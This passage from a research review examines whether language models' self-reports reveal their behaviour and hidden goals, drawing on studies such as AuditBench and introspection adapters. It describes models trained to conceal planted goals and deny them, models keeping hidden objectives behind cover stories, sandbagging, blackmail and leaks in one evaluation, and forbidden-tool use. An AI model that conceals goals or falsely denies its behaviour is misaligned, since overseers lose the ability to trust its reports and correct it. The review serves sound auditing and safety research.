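| The model, asked the same about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model, shown its own measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| A separate model, shown the same rates | 0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model, shown those items and asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, shown those items and asked about themselves | 0.35 |
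| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Direct self-report barely predicted the model's behaviour. Showing the model the exact items helped, but it did about as well when asked about AI agents in general. The general question scored 0.03 higher, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference that included zero.

Two of the higher figures need caveats. The 0.35 comes from averaging several models' answers, which cancels some of their individual errors, so it isn't a fair comparison with one model's answers. The 0.53 requires measurements of other models in the same conditions, which a developer won't have for a situation that nobody can stage. Blandfort and Pawar use it to estimate how much behaviour models share, not as a standard that self-reports must beat.

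A better test compares each model's answers with its own behaviour and with that of other models. The answers correlated at 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and at 0.25 with the behaviour of other models. The gap would have been wider if the answers had contained much self-knowledge. Frontier models' direct self-reports were also no more accurate than those of smaller models, although the confidence interval for the difference (−0.12 to 0.17) does not rule out some advantage.

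### When there is something to know

A model can't show self-knowledge on a behaviour that is the same in every model. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimate what share of the reliable variation in a model's behaviour is specific to it:

*model-specific share = 1 − (r ÷ c)²*

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and *c* is the noise ceiling. With invented numbers, if *c* is 0.90, the share is 0.04 when *r* is 0.88 and 0.75 when *r* is 0.45.

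The share was about 0.04 for exam accuracy, because the same subjects are hard for different models. Even a model with perfect self-knowledge could barely outperform predictions based only on which subjects are hard for all models, so a null result on exam accuracy is only weak evidence that a model lacks self-knowledge. The share was about 0.10 for choosing wrong answers to earn points.

The share was much higher for demographic bias, at 0.76, and for breaking airline policy, at about 0.97. On demographic bias, models that saw the items scored 0.26 both when predicting themselves and when predicting AI agents in general. This is probably the study's most informative null result, because there was plenty of model-specific behaviour to predict.

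In the airline results, models did better when asked about themselves than about agents in general (0.11 versus −0.09 for breaking policy, and 0.22 versus 0.02 for handing over the customer). These results are harder to interpret, because each underlying correlation was calculated from only seven conditions and the models saw only the opening of a long interaction. The study is good evidence that models lack self-knowledge about some single decisions, but it doesn't settle whether they lack it on long tasks.

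Predictions the model made after seeing the items did add a little information beyond what other models' behaviour provided, with a partial correlation of 0.12. That could be self-knowledge, or the model could just have read the items in a way that the other models' average didn't capture.

### Flattering answers

Models gave more favourable answers when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they estimated their own rate to be 15 percentage points lower than the rate for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when they could see the exact items. For exam accuracy, where a high rate is flattering, they estimated their own rate to be higher. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is less reliable than the comparisons they planned.

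The forbidden-tool evaluation shows how the bias could undermine a safety case. When asked directly, all twelve entries predicted that they would never use the forbidden tool. Three never did in the test conditions, but the other nine used it in roughly 42% of runs on average. The safe and unsafe models made the same prediction, so in this sample it had a likelihood ratio of 1 and was no evidence that a model was safe.

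Giving models more information did not always make their answers more candid. In the evaluation with blackmail and leaks, models saw the full scenario, including the emails, and still predicted rates near zero, an average of 33 percentage points too low. In development tests, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted that it would choose the higher-scoring exam answer 75% of the time. When the description stated that this meant choosing a wrong answer for points, its average prediction fell to zero.

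These denials need not be lies, because a model may take "Would you do this?" as a question about its principles, much as a person who says "I would never steal" may be expressing a commitment rather than making a forecast. Models seem more likely to estimate a frequency when asked about agents in general. In one set of development tests, models answered exactly zero 72% of the time when asked about themselves and 49% of the time when asked about agents in general.

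Blandfort and Pawar recommend the general question where direct measurement is impossible, because it removes much of the bias. However, its average absolute error was 27 points, against 25 for the direct self-report. A less biased answer about typical agents also doesn't solve the main problem for a developer who wants to know whether one model is unusual.

### Training a model on its own record

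One possible remedy is to teach the model how it behaves. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own answers to yes-or-no questions, to teach them how much their agreement with a statement depended on whether agreeing meant saying "yes" or "no". All four became better at predicting this tendency in themselves, but the training also changed the tendency, by an average of 0.27 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.05 in Gemma-4-31B.

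A trained model's predictions may therefore match its behaviour before training better than its behaviour after. This happened with Qwen2.5-72B, whose predictions correlated at 0.95 with its old behaviour and 0.85 with its new behaviour. For Llama, the correlations were 0.74 with the old behaviour and 0.93 with the new. A developer can't tell in advance which behaviour the predictions will match better, so it has to measure the behaviour again after training. The improvements also didn't carry over broadly to the nine evaluations.

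### Evidence that models can predict themselves

In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues reported a more favourable result. They trained one model to predict its own replies to hypothetical prompts, and trained a second model on the same information to predict the first model's replies. The first model's predictions were more accurate. They took this as evidence that the model had privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer lacks.

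Later work has weakened that conclusion. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a reply that found models predict other models better the more similar they are. A model is most similar to itself, so it should have some advantage in predicting its own behaviour even without introspection. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the test with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training each on claims about how changes to a prompt would alter a model's answer. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as the other model did.

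*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped a third model predict the first model's behaviour more than explanations by outside models did, even when the outside models were stronger. The outside models came from different families, so similarity could again account for some of the effect.

The outside observer can also be a simple classifier. In some experiments, models learn from examples to predict labels that researchers derived from the models' own activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that simple classifiers given only the input text predicted these labels as well as the models did, so the labels could be worked out from the text without access to the activations.

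*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) reports the highest success rates. Four models predicted whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, with two paraphrases of each, and then received the same requests in fresh conversations. Overall accuracy was 95.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 93.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 88.9% for GPT-5.2 and 80.0% for Llama 3.1 405B.

This experiment had no outside observer, but we can roughly estimate how accurate one would have been. The requests came in five levels of harm, and two-thirds of them were in the lowest three. Models refused only 0.3% of requests at the third level and 57% at the fourth. Suppose they almost always answered requests at the two lowest levels and refused those at the highest. Someone who predicted refusal for the top two levels and an answer for the rest would then be right about 93% of the time, without knowing anything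 about the particular model.

Accuracy was much lower, between 56% and 79%, on requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, where such a rule would struggle. Gondil points out that variable behaviour is harder for anyone to predict, so this drop isn't necessarily a failure of self-knowledge. Some of the errors also made a model look more cautious than it was. Claude Sonnet 4 predicted a refusal and then complied 60 times, and made the opposite mistake only three times, though GPT-5.2's errors were fairly balanced.

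Stated preferences can predict choices too. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated their motivation for individual tasks. In separate conversations, they chose one of two tasks and carried it out. The chosen tasks had been rated about 12 points higher on average than the rejected ones. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), rankings fitted to seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes predicted further choices of the same kind with 94% accuracy. These results show that models' preferences are consistent, but not that an outside observer would have predicted the choices less accurately. The second paper's subtitle also refers to a "utility-behavior gap", so consistent choices between described outcomes may not carry over to what a model works for.

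### Questionnaires and conduct

Questionnaire studies usually test whether models that describe themselves as more cautious than other models really are more cautious. This differs from testing whether a report predicts the model's own behaviour, because a model could correctly report which situations make it cautious and still report incorrectly how it compares with other models.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* compared models' self-reports with their behaviour. 151 people and a panel of AI judges rated the models' replies to ordinary requests. The human and AI ratings correlated at 0.51 on average, but the models' self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09. Concepts borrowed from human personality tests can't explain this gap, because the questions covered habits specific to language models.

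Guardedness, or how readily a model refuses or adds cautions, is the trait most relevant to safety. People distinguished models on guardedness more reliably than on any other trait, yet the models' self-reports correlated with people's ratings at −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly above average. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but with only 25 models the confidence interval included zero.

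On responsiveness, which covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings and at 0.18 with people's. The difference was only just statistically significant and came from a single uncorrected test. Still, a developer who checked self-reports only against AI judges might conclude that they were valid when people's ratings would not support that conclusion.

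Other studies have found similar gaps with different measures:

- *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned questionnaire statements into closely matching scenarios. Self-reports from 25 models still predicted behaviour in those scenarios poorly.
- Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, compared 17 models' scores on a sexism questionnaire with the reference letters they wrote, and scores on a racism questionnaire with their housing recommendations. Some of the correlations were negative.
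- *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models to pick their typical behaviour on 23 aspects of everyday agent tasks. Their choices only partly matched what they did.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, think better questions alone would not solve the problem. An agent is a language model inside software that gives it tools, memory and a stream of information. A questionnaire might tell a model that it will be replaced tomorrow and ask whether it would copy itself. An agent would have to work out that it was being replaced from emails, chat messages and files, and nobody would point out that it faced a moral choice. It could also act through many steps that each look harmless, adjusting its plan as it went and reasoning at length before each step. A questionnaire answer would predict the agent's behaviour only if the model made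 the same choice despite these differences.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite studies in which models that refused harmful requests in conversation carried out the same requests as agents. These studies are direct evidence against relying on answers given in a chat. The wider argument gives a reason to expect chat answers to be poor predictors of agents' behaviour in general, but it can't show that every tendency changes when a model gets tools, and they call both their reasoning and their evidence preliminary. The argument also applies mainly to models questioned outside the agent's software. A developer could question the agent itself in the middle of a task, although the question might change what the agent did next.

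### What would reconcile the results

An experiment with 11 models suggests that this last effect explains some of the disagreement. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced broad personality questions with questions about a specific task, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game. They correlated each model's answers with its behaviour across different prompts and settings. They measured the behaviour either later in the same conversation or in a separate one.

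| Task | Correlation, same conversation | Correlation, separate conversations | Consistency of the behaviour between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Giving in to social pressure | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Broad personality scores predicted almost nothing, whether the questionnaire and the behaviour test shared a conversation or not, so specific questions help. But the models' apparent self-knowledge about social pressure disappeared when the questionnaire was out of view. Their answers stayed fairly stable between the two arrangements, but their behaviour changed. Answering the questionnaire had probably influenced the behaviour, so the report looked accurate because it worked partly as an instruction. Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive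 overall correlation between report and behaviour in separate conversations.

The implicit-bias result was stable, but models gave more stereotyped answers when they stated a stronger intention to avoid bias. A developer who knew about this pattern could still use the reports to predict behaviour, but anyone who took them at face value would be misled.

It also matters whether a model is predicting a single reply or a rate across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model may be able to predict one reply by working through the prompt much as it would when answering, whereas a rate across many situations isn't present in any single run of the network. They have some evidence for this. When they trained Llama-3.3-70B to predict features of its own replies to single prompts, its accuracy on new kinds of prompt rose from 46% to 74%, but the average correlation between its direct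 self-reports and its behaviour barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19.

The verdict can also depend on what the outsider knows. In the experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, fine-tuned models reported randomly chosen preferences far better than the original models did. Someone with the training examples could have worked out those preferences too, perhaps more accurately. But the reports were specific to the fine-tuned models and would have been useful to anyone without the examples. For a safety case, a model's report only needs to add something to what the developer already knows, even if another observer could know the model better than it knows itself.

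A single experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could take two closely related models, find requests that one usually refuses and the other usually answers, and ask each to predict both models' behaviour in separate conversations. The models would predict both single replies and rates across many settings. General knowledge of AI assistants would not help them tell the two apart, because the models behave differently on every request. Because the models are closely related, similarity would also explain less of any advantage a model had in predicting itself. If that advantage were limited to single replies, the model would probably be simulating the answer, which is of little use when nobody can write down the dangerous prompt. An advantage on rates would be much more useful, because a hidden goal is a tendency across situations.

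## Tests on models whose goals are known

Researchers cannot measure how often ordinary models deny having hidden goals, because they do not know which models have them. They can instead train a hidden goal into some models and not others, then ask both groups the same questions.

### Comparing two groups

Psychologists call this a known-groups test. It suits questions that people have reasons to answer falsely. Suppose a clinic wants to know whether the question "Do you have a drinking problem?" can detect alcohol dependence. Clinicians use long interviews and medical records to find 100 people who are dependent and 100 people of similar age and background who are not. An interviewer who doesn't know who belongs to which group then asks everyone the question. Suppose 80 of the dependent people and four of the others say yes. The other 20 dependent people falsely denied having a problem.

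That 20% depends on where the clinic found its dependent group. People in a treatment programme have usually admitted the problem to somebody already, so they probably deny it less often than people who are still hiding it. The clinic could badly underestimate false denials among the people it most wants to find.

The version for models has five steps:

1. Train several models to have a goal or behaviour, and check that they show it.
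2. Give matched models the same kind of training without the goal.
3. Ask every model the same questions in fresh conversations.
4. Have a judge who doesn't know which model gave which answer sort the answers into admissions and denials.
5. Count the admissions and denials in each group.

The second step matters because any extra training can change how a model talks about itself. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes five suitable pairs, built from a model with 8 billion parameters. One model in each pair misbehaves in a specific way, such as arguing against the shutdown of an AI system, but only when its standing instructions suggest that oversight is weak. The other model learned from the same user prompts paired with well-behaved answers, so those prompts can't explain any difference in how the two models answer a question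 about hidden behaviour.

The counts give the likelihood ratio for each report. If 100 models with a goal and 100 matched models without it answered like the people in the clinic, the ratio would be 0.20/0.96, or about 0.21, for a denial and 0.80/0.04, or 20, for an admission. An initial estimate of 5% that a model has the goal would fall to about 1.1% after a denial and rise to about 51% after an admission.

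### Models trained not to confess

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for testing methods of finding hidden behaviour. Each was built from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, and has one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours are obvious, such as flattering every user. Others appear only in certain contexts, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback.

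The team planted each behaviour in two ways. It trained some models on 6,000 chat transcripts, half of which showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had shown it. At this stage, all the models trained on documents often confessed. Most models trained on transcripts didn't confess reliably, though some did when the researchers forced them to begin their reply with suitable words.

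This difference suggests that the same behaviour can produce different self-reports depending on how a model acquired it. A model trained on documents that describe the behaviour could confess by repeating them, while a model trained only on examples would have to find its own description. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, a research note, gives a reason to suspect repetition. The researchers collected 18,584 completions from smaller AuditBench models that had learned from documents, without telling the models to play PRISM-4. In 15.2% of the completions, the model still mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer. Of 300 such leaks sampled, 41% were unrelated to the prompt, and about half of those also described the hidden behaviour as established fact, which would look like an admission in an interview.

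Sheshadri and colleagues wanted harder targets, so they trained the models not to confess. An automated interrogator first drew out confessions, and another model rewrote the replies to remove them. Some models then learned to imitate the rewritten replies. Training others to avoid the original confessions as well suppressed confessing more effectively. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all 56 models still showed their behaviours more strongly than the untrained Llama model did.

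Because the researchers deliberately raised the denial rate, a developer can't use AuditBench to estimate how often models with hidden goals would deny them. It is more useful for testing whether other methods work when a model's denials are worthless. An investigating AI agent with ordinary chat access and ten guesses about each model found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The agent often succeeded by watching the model flatter someone rather than by getting it to confess.

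The researchers tried to make the models more candid by adding an activation pattern associated with honesty, but the models often confessed to bad behaviour they didn't have. The agent's success rate fell to 22.3%.

### How many cases a test contains

Suppose that a new method got all 56 AuditBench models to admit their behaviours. The true rate of false denials could still be above zero, because 56 models might all admit by luck. If the true rate is *p* and the models are independent, the chance of seeing no false denials in *n* models is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

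*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

For 56 models the bound is about 5%. But AuditBench has only 14 distinct behaviours, each planted in four models using different combinations of training methods. If a model's answer depends mainly on which behaviour was planted, the four versions are nearly one case, and the bound is closer to the one for 14 cases, about 19%.

The truth probably lies somewhere between the two. Survey researchers have a rough correction for samples that come in clusters. With clusters of *m* cases whose results have a correlation of *ρ*, the effective sample size is:

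*effective n = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)*

| Correlation between models with the same behaviour | Effective number of cases | Upper bound on false denials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 22 | 13% |
| 1 | 14 | 19% |

A denial can lower the estimated chance of a hidden goal from 5% to 0.5% only if fewer than about 9.5% of models with the goal would deny it. The bound is low enough with 56 cases but not with 14. A test would need about 30 distinct behaviours with no false denials, or about 48 with one.

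Asking each model a thousand questions doesn't help much, because it gives a more precise estimate for that model but no information about a new goal. The formula also doesn't account for how the researchers chose these 14 behaviours, so even the wider bound applies only to goals that resemble them.

Tests of admissions need enough controls for a similar reason. If none of 50 matched controls without the goal admits to having it, the true rate of false admissions could still be almost 6%. The likelihood ratio for an admission could then be as low as 17, even if every model with the goal admits to it.

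### Training a model to admit its mistakes

Researchers can train a model to answer more honestly instead of looking for a better question. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried this on GPT-4.1 in *Spilling the Beans*, using a small set of factual questions unrelated to hidden goals.

The researchers wrote 385 school-level questions and used each one twice, once with the assistant giving the right answer and once with it giving a wrong one. In both versions, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. The researchers trained the model on both the answer and the reply, so it learned to make some mistakes as well as to admit them. On new questions, the trained model gave false answers 39% of the time and correctly judged whether its answers were true 96% of the time.

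The test used four long tasks in which the model's standing instructions could include a hidden objective and an order to keep it secret. In the first task, the model tutored the user while trying to obtain their email address. In the second, it was again a tutor, but tried to get the user to accept a suspicious link. In the third, it booked travel and secretly favoured one expensive airline, and in the fourth, it planned a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outsider. For each task, the researchers collected 20 transcripts with the hidden objective and 20 without, then questioned the model ten times about each transcript.

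| Measure | Original GPT-4.1 | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of hidden objectives (F1 score) | 0 | 0.98 |
| Details of the objective recovered, by task | 0% | 28–100% |
| Obeying standing instructions when a user contradicts them | 72% | 61% |

The F1 score combines the share of hidden objectives that the model admits with the share of its admissions that are true. When it had no hidden objective, the trained model claimed to have one 0–1% of the time. If the groups with and without hidden objectives were equal in size, that rate and the F1 score imply that the model admitted to about 96 or 97% of the real ones. A denial would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.03 to 0.04, which would lower a 5% estimated probability of a hidden objective to about 0.2%. The original model always denied having a hidden objective, so its denials carried almost no information.

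The test covered only four objectives, so these figures are weaker evidence for a safety case than they look. Repeating the interviews makes the results more precise only for those four. If each objective counts as one case, the upper bound on the rate of false denials would be about 53% even with a perfect result.

The model could also read its objectives in its instructions, so the experiment tested only whether it would report them truthfully. It admitted its objectives whether or not it had achieved them. Li and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to objectives learned in training, since a model might pursue such an objective without being able to describe it.

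The training made the model less likely to follow its standing instructions, which included not disclosing the objective, and this could also explain part of the improvement. Li and colleagues think it contributed but was probably not the main cause.

In a harder version of the test, the model had an innocent cover story to use if questioned. The trained model still revealed as much as before on three of the four tasks. Forcing a reply to begin with a confession was less reliable. This technique recovered every detail from Claude Sonnet 4 when there was no cover story. When there was one, Claude mentioned it in 97–100% of the interviews, and the share of true details fell by 40–48% on three tasks.

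Of the questions tested, asking about a secret objective worked best and asking whether the model's responses were harmful worked worst. The researchers suspect that earlier training makes models reluctant to call themselves harmful, and some of the objectives were undesirable without being clearly harmful.

### One adapter for many models

A model that learned its goal in training has no instructions to read that goal from. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models to describe behaviours learned in training. An introspection adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers can attach to any model derived from the same original.

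First, the researchers fine-tune 682 copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have known behaviours. These fall into eight categories, including odd habits, triggered behaviours, and harmful roles. For each copy, they write a first-person description of its behaviour, such as a statement that it adds errors when asked to fix spelling.

Next, they attach the same adapter to one copy after another and ask general questions about unusual behaviour. They adjust only the adapter's weights, to reduce this quantity:

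*loss = average of −log P(description of copy i, given the question, copy i and the adapter)*

The loss falls as each copy gives its own description a higher probability. The same adapter has to produce different descriptions in different copies, even when the question is identical. It can't do this by storing a single answer, so it has to draw on differences between the copies.

The adapter can still learn to produce reports of plausible but invented behaviours, so in a final stage the researchers apply it to copies they kept out of the earlier training. An AI judge scores each answer for accuracy, and further training makes accurate answers more likely than inaccurate ones. The researchers can then apply the finished adapter to a new model whose behaviour was not part of its training.

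Shenoy and colleagues tested several versions of the adapter on models from other projects.

| Test | With the adapter | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating agent's success on AuditBench | 59% | 53% with the next-best tool |
| Behaviours admitted by a model with 52 related behaviours | 16 | 2 without the adapter |
| Responses claiming sandbagging, from two sandbagging models | 33.0% | 15.8% from comparison models |
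| Answers describing a behaviour that the original model already had | 8–10% | 22–26% when the behaviour came later |

The AuditBench lead may be smaller than it looks. Sheshadri and colleagues found an error in the training data of some of their models, retrained those models and repeated their experiments, and the best of their own tools now scores 58.0%. These rates also measure how often an agent finds the behaviour when given ten guesses, which is easier than getting one truthful answer to one question.

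The adapter's own answers are closer to a self-report. It gave at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models and none for the other six. Even if all 56 models are treated as independent, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 20%. Each model also answered many questions, so a single correct description among many wrong ones counted as a success.

The model with 52 related behaviours is a copy of one that Anthropic built for an earlier exercise. It had learned to exploit supposed errors in reward models, which are separate programs that often score a model's answers during training. For instance, it put chocolate in unsuitable recipes. It had also learned to hide its reason for doing so. With the adapter, it described 16 of the behaviours, including one that it had inferred rather than learned directly, but it never reported its goal of pleasing reward models. A safety case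 about hidden goals needs that information, because a developer could correct all 16 behaviours and leave the goal in place.

In another test, the team used nine models that answered harmful requests in encoded text but behaved normally in plain English. A program summarised the adapter's answers into five guesses, which identified the willingness to help with harmful requests 57.8% of the time, but the adapter never mentioned the encoding.

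### When admitting becomes a habit

A model that learns to confess may simply learn that confession is the expected answer. The test on sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability, shows how much this can weaken the evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute had used the two sandbagging models in an exercise where none of ten detection methods reliably identified them. With the adapter, these models claimed some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of responses, but AuditBench models with other bad behaviours also claimed it in 15.8%.

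The likelihood ratio for such a claim is 33.0/15.8, or about 2, which would raise an initial estimate of 5% to about 10%. A response that didn't mention sandbagging would have a ratio of 0.80 and lower the same 5% estimate only to 4%. As with repeated denials, a developer can't multiply these ratios over many responses from the same model.

The claims were also often wrong in detail. Many followed the pattern of the adapter's training data, in which a model fails a particular kind of question unless the user supplies a password. The researchers tested only two sandbagging models and had no well-behaved model as a control. They say the adapter may have picked up some other similarity between these two models and the sandbaggers it was trained on.

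The adapter often invented behaviours from its training set when they were absent, especially in the original model. For one of the models that answered in code, the adapter's first of five guesses was that the model played down medical emergencies, one of the adapter's common inventions. The mixture of training models also affected how readily it reported problems. In one comparison, adding a set of models with benign roles cut its average rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench from 40.5% to 25.6%. The researchers think that so many harmless examples made the adapter less likely to report harm. A developer could therefore raise or lower the admission rate by choosing different training examples, without making the reports any better informed.

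Training can still be useful, because a known-groups test would detect a general habit of confessing. Models without the goal would also confess to having it, producing a high rate of false admissions. The rate in *Spilling the Beans* was only 0–1%, which is good evidence against a general habit, at least in that setting.

Li and colleagues also found signs that the model had learned more than a phrase. They chose hard questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same answer, which it presumably believed. One version of the training taught the model to say whether its answers were true, and another taught it to say whether they matched what it believed. The first had little effect on its honesty about hidden objectives, while the second restored much of the original effect. Both used the same "yes" and "no" replies, so a verbal habit alone would not explain the difference.

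The model revealed details of its hidden objectives only if it had learned to make the mistakes itself. When the researchers wrote wrong answers into the conversation and trained the model only to admit them, it revealed no details. It is unknown whether the same would hold for goals that come from training.

Training on questions with both possible answers is another way to limit invented admissions. Shenoy and colleagues tried adding questions that described a specific behaviour and asked whether the model had it. Accuracy on new questions of this kind rose above 90%. Such questions suit a safety case better than openly asking the model to describe something unusual, because the developer can count correct and incorrect answers for both groups.

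### A trained reporter as a new instrument

Training a model to report also changes the model. An admission rate measured with an adapter is not evidence of how often the model would admit the goal without it, or vice versa. A developer who wants to use the adapter in a safety case has to test the model and adapter together as a separate system.

The adapter doesn't have to be part of the model that the public uses, as long as it leaves the goal unchanged. Similarly, doctors inject a dye to make a tumour visible on a scan. The dye doesn't have to stay in the patient, but doctors need to know that it doesn't create or remove the tumour and that it reliably shows a tumour when one is there.

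Li and colleagues found that their training made no significant difference to how often GPT-4.1 completed its hidden objectives or avoided detection by a monitoring model. They also left the working model unchanged and asked a separately trained copy about its transcripts. The copy was slightly worse at detecting objectives, considerably worse at giving details, and no longer able to resist the cover stories. It could read the hidden instructions in the transcripts, which would not be possible if the goal were held in another model's weights.

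Some evidence suggests that introspection adapters bring out information a model already has. In a smaller model, adding a single fixed pattern to the activations made correct descriptions 2.4 times as common, and a pattern that simple can hardly contain hundreds of separate descriptions. Before attaching an adapter, the researchers also found words related to one planted habit in the model's intermediate layers, although the model didn't mention the habit in its answer.

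They don't claim that this is introspection in a strict sense. The tests of shared computation by Atkinson and colleagues could help here by showing whether the components that drive a behaviour also drive the adapter's description of it.

An adapter also works only on models derived from the same original. A developer who builds a new model has to make hundreds of new copies, train another adapter and repeat the known-groups test. Results from a smaller or older model may suggest what to expect, but the developer can't use them as the new model's error rates.

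### Planted goals and natural ones

Researchers usually plant goals in test models through brief extra training on a narrow topic, whereas the goals that worry developers would arise by accident during ordinary training. A planted goal might be easier for the model to report because it stands out from everything else the model has learned.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to build 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that most models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Even so, tools for reading the models' activations detected the quirk much more easily in some of these models than in others.

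One of the seven methods was more realistic because it worked the quirk into the data for an ordinary stage of post-training, and the resulting quirks were often harder to find. Quirks that a model had learned by imitating another model's replies were generally harder still. Szablewski and colleagues didn't study self-reports, and their models had only about a billion parameters. But AuditBench's models confessed more or less readily depending on how they had learned their behaviours, so it would be rash to assume that the training method has no effect on self-reports.

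The last row of the table of adapter results comes closer to the natural case. Shenoy and colleagues made copies of two AuditBench models with further behaviours added, trained an adapter for each model to report only those additions, and then asked about the behaviour that had been there from the start. Only 8% of one model's answers and 10% of the other's described it, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers had added the same behaviour after training the adapter. Without an adapter, the figure was zero. The method can therefore sometimes find older behaviours, but it works best on recent changes.

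No experiment can remove this objection completely. When researchers are certain that a model has a natural goal, they have usually discovered it by some other means, and goals that are easy to discover may be unusual in other ways. Researchers can, however, plant goals by several methods, develop the questions or adapter on some of them, and measure error rates on the rest. If the error rates vary widely with the method, the developer should use the worst rate rather than the average.

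A question that fails to reveal planted goals might still reveal natural ones. AuditBench's models were trained directly not to confess their goals, and a model that acquired a goal by accident might never receive such training. Developers should therefore report results separately for models with and without it.

### What makes a model organism sound

A known-groups test can also go wrong if the training damaged the model. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) propose three criteria for checking a model organism against the model it came from. They developed the criteria for tools that inspect a model's internals, but each has a counterpart in tests of self-report.

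| Criterion | What to check | What could go wrong in a self-report test |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The model shows it when it should, and not otherwise | The model truthfully denies a behaviour that it never learned |
| General ability | Knowledge and conversation stay close to the original's | The model is unable to give a sensible answer |
| Naturalness | Reasoning text and activations look normal on unrelated tasks | Leaked training text passes for an admission |

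All three problems occur in practice. Some of the models that Shenoy and colleagues used for training never showed the behaviour they were supposed to have in later tests. Wang and colleagues describe a model that had learned to answer only "yes" or "no" when deciding whether to buy a car, and that gave no explanation when asked for one. A tester relying on self-reports could mistake this for concealment, when the model had simply lost the ability to explain itself.

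The leaks that Arcadia Alignment found are an example of the third problem. In a comment on the same note, another research team reported that an agent could find AuditBench behaviours 73% of the time with a tool that ranks a model's outputs by how likely they are to reveal such leaks. This kind of success may not carry over to goals that arise naturally, because they would not come with thousands of documents describing them.

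People disagree about how badly current models are damaged. Arcadia Alignment also found that some model organisms were worse at following instructions and had less consistent preferences than the originals. One smaller AuditBench model used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%. An AuditBench developer replied that the team had trained those smaller models without reasoning and had hardly used them, since the main results came from the Llama versions. Another commenter considered most of the evidence weak but agreed that the planted behaviours stood out too much for a good test of auditing. In the current version of their paper, Sheshadri and colleagues report that three retrained Llama models kept an average of 95.4% of the original's score on instruction-following tests.

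Damage to a model's abilities doesn't shift test results in a consistent direction. Wang and colleagues trained medical models to be biased about patients' gender, age or race. Among models with the gender bias, those that had kept more of their conversational ability showed less sign of the bias in their activations. Among models with the race bias, those that had kept more of their medical accuracy showed more sign of it in their activations and mentioned it more often in their reasoning. A developer therefore can't correct for damage by assuming that it makes results too optimistic or too pessimistic.

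Wang and colleagues recommend training on pairs of better and worse answers, which usually did less damage than training a model to imitate examples. They advise against routinely adding general chat data, because it left recognisable marks on the models' reasoning text. They also move the trained weights part of the way back towards the original:

*new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights*

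The model keeps all of the added training at *q* = 1 and is the original model at *q* = 0. One model with the age bias was about as biased at *q* = 0.8 as at *q* = 1. Lower values brought its medical accuracy closer to the original's, but at 0.6 and below its bias was too weak for it to qualify.

Researchers testing self-reports should also control what the training text says about the model, so that the model can't just recite a description or a denial from it. The cleanest test would train the model on examples that show the goal in action without naming it, and train a matched control on the same prompts with ordinary answers.

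## Intervening on internal states to test reports

A model organism's admission of its goal may be correct but not grounded in that goal, since training can instil the two separately. Testing more models with the same training won't reveal this, because the goal and the admission will still appear together.

Researchers can test whether a language model's report depends on an internal state by changing that state, keeping the text of the conversation the same, and seeing whether the report changes too. A mechanic can test a car's fuel gauge in a similar way. If the gauge reads half full every time someone checks it, and the tank really is half full each time, the needle could be working or stuck. The mechanic can find out by draining some fuel, leaving everything else alone, and seeing whether the needle falls.

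### Four criteria for introspection

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used this approach in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Under his definition, a model shows introspective awareness of an internal state if its description of the state meets four criteria:

- **Accuracy.** The description is true.
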